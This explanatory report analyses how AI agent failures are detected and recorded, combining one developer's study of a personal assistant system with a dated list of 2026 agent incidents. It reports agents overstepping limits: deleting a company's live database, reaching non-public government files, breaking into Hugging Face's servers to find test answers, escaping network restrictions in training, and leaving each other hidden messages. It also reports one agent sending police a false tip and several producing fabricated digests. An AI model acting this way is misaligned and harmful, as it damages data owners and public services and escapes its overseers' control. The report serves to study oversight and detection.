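In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system was blocking them. It was also blocking Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. Wu spent several weeks of this period ruling out six wrong explanations, so only part of the 60 days was detection delay. The case is still worrying because a broken backup can make an action irreversible while everyone still thinks they can undo it. If an agent had damaged a file during the 60 days, the owner might have found no recent copy on the drive.

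People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the 22 failures, or roughly 15. One clue was that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing through most of the incidents. This comparison understates what the tests catch, because a failure that a test caught immediately never entered the record. But it does show that a large set of tests can miss failures that a reader notices.

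The 70% is the share of discovered failures that people found, so it can't be used as the detection probability in the earlier formulas, which is the share of all failures that people find. If another 50 failures were still hidden when the study ended, people had found about 15 out of 72, or 21%.

For months, 67 of the checks ran empty code and passed every time because of a mismatch in how the program looked for its instructions. Wu discovered this by planting a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass anyway. This kind of test takes little effort and can reveal that a check's detection probability is zero.

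Wu also checked whether the automated audit that existed at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. It could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. It had no category for the kind of problem involved in 12 of them. New checks added afterward at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. The audit was therefore much better at catching repeats than new problems.

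### Errors that turned into readable text

In four of the incidents, a language model received corrupted input and produced output that looked right. Nothing in the image experiments resembled this, because an overcooked picture looks wrong. In one incident, a faulty character made a request fail, and the error message ended up among the notes the assistant was supposed to summarize. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as an ordinary digest. The most important repair was a tiny change that kept error messages out of the notes.

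In another case, a digest announced the public release of a version of the owner's project that existed only in an internal log. The model had received a list of recent papers as background and inferred that the project must have been released. In a third case, the model failed to answer, leftover headings filled a weekly review, and the program recorded the model as the author. The review looked plausible enough that people reading it casually didn't notice the problem for weeks.

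Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible." They are harder to catch by reading than a missing or shallow digest, because the reader has to know something about the subject. The owner of a project knows whether it has shipped, but a reader who doesn't follow Hugging Face could easily believe the invented crisis.

Wu tried using an AI system to do some of this reading by reviewing the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off. A person using the product for half an hour each week still found more than the automated checks did.

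These results come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped write the reports and the paper, and no one else independently repeated the work. The assistant had been running only since early March, so by the end of the study no failure could have stayed hidden for much more than three months. Failures could stay hidden much longer in a system that has run for years.

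### Incidents by date

News reports and company disclosures cover more kinds of agent than Wu's study does. The table lists cases from 2026 in the order they occurred, as far as the dates are known. The second column shows whether each incident happened while a developer was testing or training a model, or during ordinary use of an agent.

| Case | Setting | Act | Discovery | Made public | Recovery |
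|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database deleted | Ordinary use | April 24 | By April 25 | April 25 | Data restored by April 27 |
| Gemini intrusions at other companies | Unclear | May | By September | September | Unclear |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | Probably testing or training | June 18 | By September 10, when OpenAI told the government | September | Nobody can undo access to non-public files |
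| Break-in at Hugging Face | Test | July 11–13 | By July 16 | July 16 | OpenAI moved to contain its agents after July 20 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Test | July 18 | Late September | October 9 | A filter had marked the tip as spam |
| Training run that contacted an outside chatbot | Training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Late September | Engineers stopped the run by hand |
| Swedish television season lost | Ordinary use, but AI's role is disputed | By October | By October | October | Editors must start again from raw footage |

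The dates in the discovery column are mostly upper limits. A company may have noticed a problem well before it told anyone.

### Whether PocketOS got its data back

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database and backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page both date the deletion to April 24. Crane described 30 hours of trouble in a post on April 25.

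Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. According to Techzine, the company couldn't fully recover the previous few months. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that a three-month-old backup survived but everything since was permanently lost. Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

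*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and the head of Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirm that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and shows Crane's post announcing it, dated April 27. Leib dates the announcement to Sunday, April 26, which may only reflect a difference in time zones. The reports of permanent loss match the situation before Railway found the data. Crane had publicly blamed Railway, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success.

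The deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and recovery depended on separate disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site, which Crane didn't know about. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than irreversible, because people outside PocketOS had to find and restore the data. PocketOS's customers had still lost hours to emergency paperwork.

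Another Railway customer got a less hopeful answer in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after asking for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through Railway's dashboard. The thread doesn't mention an agent, but it suggests that whether a deletion counts as reversible can depend on who answers the request and how hard they look.

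Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route that Cursor used. Crane noticed the loss soon enough that such a delay would have helped.

The case also shows why labels such as Anthropic's are difficult to assign. The agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a model labeling the call might have made the same assumption and marked it reversible. A labeler who knew that the live data was on the volume and had read Railway's documentation would have marked it irreversible, but that label would also have been wrong, because Railway recovered the data.

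### The missing television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources said Mastiff, the production company, had given the agent access to its server shortly before the files disappeared. The raw footage survived, but nobody could recover the edit. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November 22 to an unspecified date in 2027.

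The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's account changed during the day. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its program director then said that no agent had acted independently and that the main problem was a failed backup system. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

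These statements may conflict less than they seem to, since giving an agent permission to delete files is a human mistake. But TV4 explicitly denied that AI was the cause, and Aftonbladet's sources were unnamed, so the case shouldn't count as an established agent failure. The backup failure is better supported because TV4 acknowledged it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* also treats the cause as uncertain and the backup failure as clear.

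Editors can make another season from the raw footage, which would compensate for the lost work but not restore it. The new season may differ from the original, and one of Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. As with Wu's external drive, the weakness in the backups apparently mattered only when somebody needed them.

### Intrusions that came to light later

When an agent reads files it shouldn't, the files stay in place and the owner can still use them. In June, OpenAI's agents reached public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and social payments. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The report doesn't link the agents to any customer, so the access probably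 came from testing or training.

Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to report it, and the total doesn't show how long each took. Better monitoring would have helped most if OpenAI noticed on day 80, but if it noticed on day 10, the larger problem was the 74 days before it told the agency.

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light much faster. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on July 16, within days. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and had gone into Hugging Face's live servers to look for answers. In its August technical report, OpenAI also found that the models had been leaving each other messages since May, so a related problem had been developing for about two months before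 the break-in made it obvious.

Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini models got into other companies' systems in May, but Google didn't confirm this until September. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* groups Google's disclosures with similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that grouping doesn't establish whether the intrusions arose in testing.

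A failure can continue long after it is detected. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got past restrictions on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it. A detection probability of 100% and a delay of 15 minutes would score very well in the earlier formulas, but those formulas assume that somebody can act on what the checker finds.

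OpenAI also identified 53 instances of its systems posting users' images to image-hosting sites. These users hadn't opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but they may not have expected their pictures to appear in public.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which it had discovered in late September. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public website to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, it sent the tip on July 18, during what Anthropic told the police was automated testing. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

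The tip did little damage because a filter marked it as spam and investigators never reviewed it, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites*. The filter protected the police but didn't alert Anthropic that its model was sending false information. Any system that blocks another's mistakes without reporting them can prevent harm while leaving the mistakes undiscovered. Similarly, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications that the US State Department didn't process because all of them were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

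Incidents in tests and training are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave, because developers often give models unusual tasks or deliberately put them under pressure. But they are good evidence about a proposal from the debate over faces, which was to let a system make its mistakes in a simulation where nobody gets hurt. These incidents involved a real police website and Hugging Face's real servers. A test is as reversible as a simulation only if the developer has closed every route from the test to the outside world, and in these cases the developers found out later that they hadn't.

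### What incident lists leave out

An incident list contains only failures that somebody discovered and made public, so it is more likely to miss failures that are hard to notice. PocketOS discovered its loss quickly because its software needed the database, but an organization whose files have been copied may not notice any change.

Suppose agents cause 100 harmful deletions and 100 intrusions in a year. If people discover and report 90% of the deletions but only 20% of the intrusions, the year's list of incidents will contain 90 deletions and 20 intrusions. A reader who assumed the list was complete would think deletions were four and a half times as common as intrusions. They would also think people usually discover failures quickly, because the failures that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing.

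News outlets can also report deletions that no one has confirmed. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only source was a Reddit post that had since disappeared. Incident lists can therefore include deletions that never happened, and they can also miss real intrusions.

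A rise in reported incidents may also come from a more thorough search. Several incidents disclosed in September and October happened in May, June and July. OpenAI and Anthropic had been reviewing past activity, and each old incident they found entered the public record with a later date. Counting incidents by month of disclosure would make agents appear to have suddenly become much worse in September. Counting them by the month they happened would make recent months look better than they were, because those months contain the most undiscovered failures.

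The public cases are a small part of what the companies are examining. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Tom's Hardware, these include failed and successful attempts, and most have caused no harm outside the companies. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behavior.

Such a count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Twenty thousand incidents would be 2% of a million tests but only 0.02% of a hundred million. For comparison, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, but the rate should be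 much lower on ordinary tasks that the model can complete as instructed.

Even a well-documented case can be recorded incorrectly. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident-monitor entry dated April 27, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway helped recover the data. Someone estimating how often agents cause permanent loss could count PocketOS or leave it out, depending on which list they used.

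On October 9, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties about security incidents involving their models, The Business Times reports. This should shorten the time between discovering an incident and disclosing it, but it can't shorten the time before discovery. It could even give a company a reason not to look too closely, unless somebody also checks how well it monitors its agents.

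Researchers could better estimate how often agents fail silently by examining every run in a fixed set, including those that appear successful. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) took roughly this approach with 1,030 recorded runs on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. An AI provider could do the same with a random sample of its customers' jobs. It would need the customers' permission to check the emails, payments and files the agents handled, since its own logs may show only what the agents tried to do.
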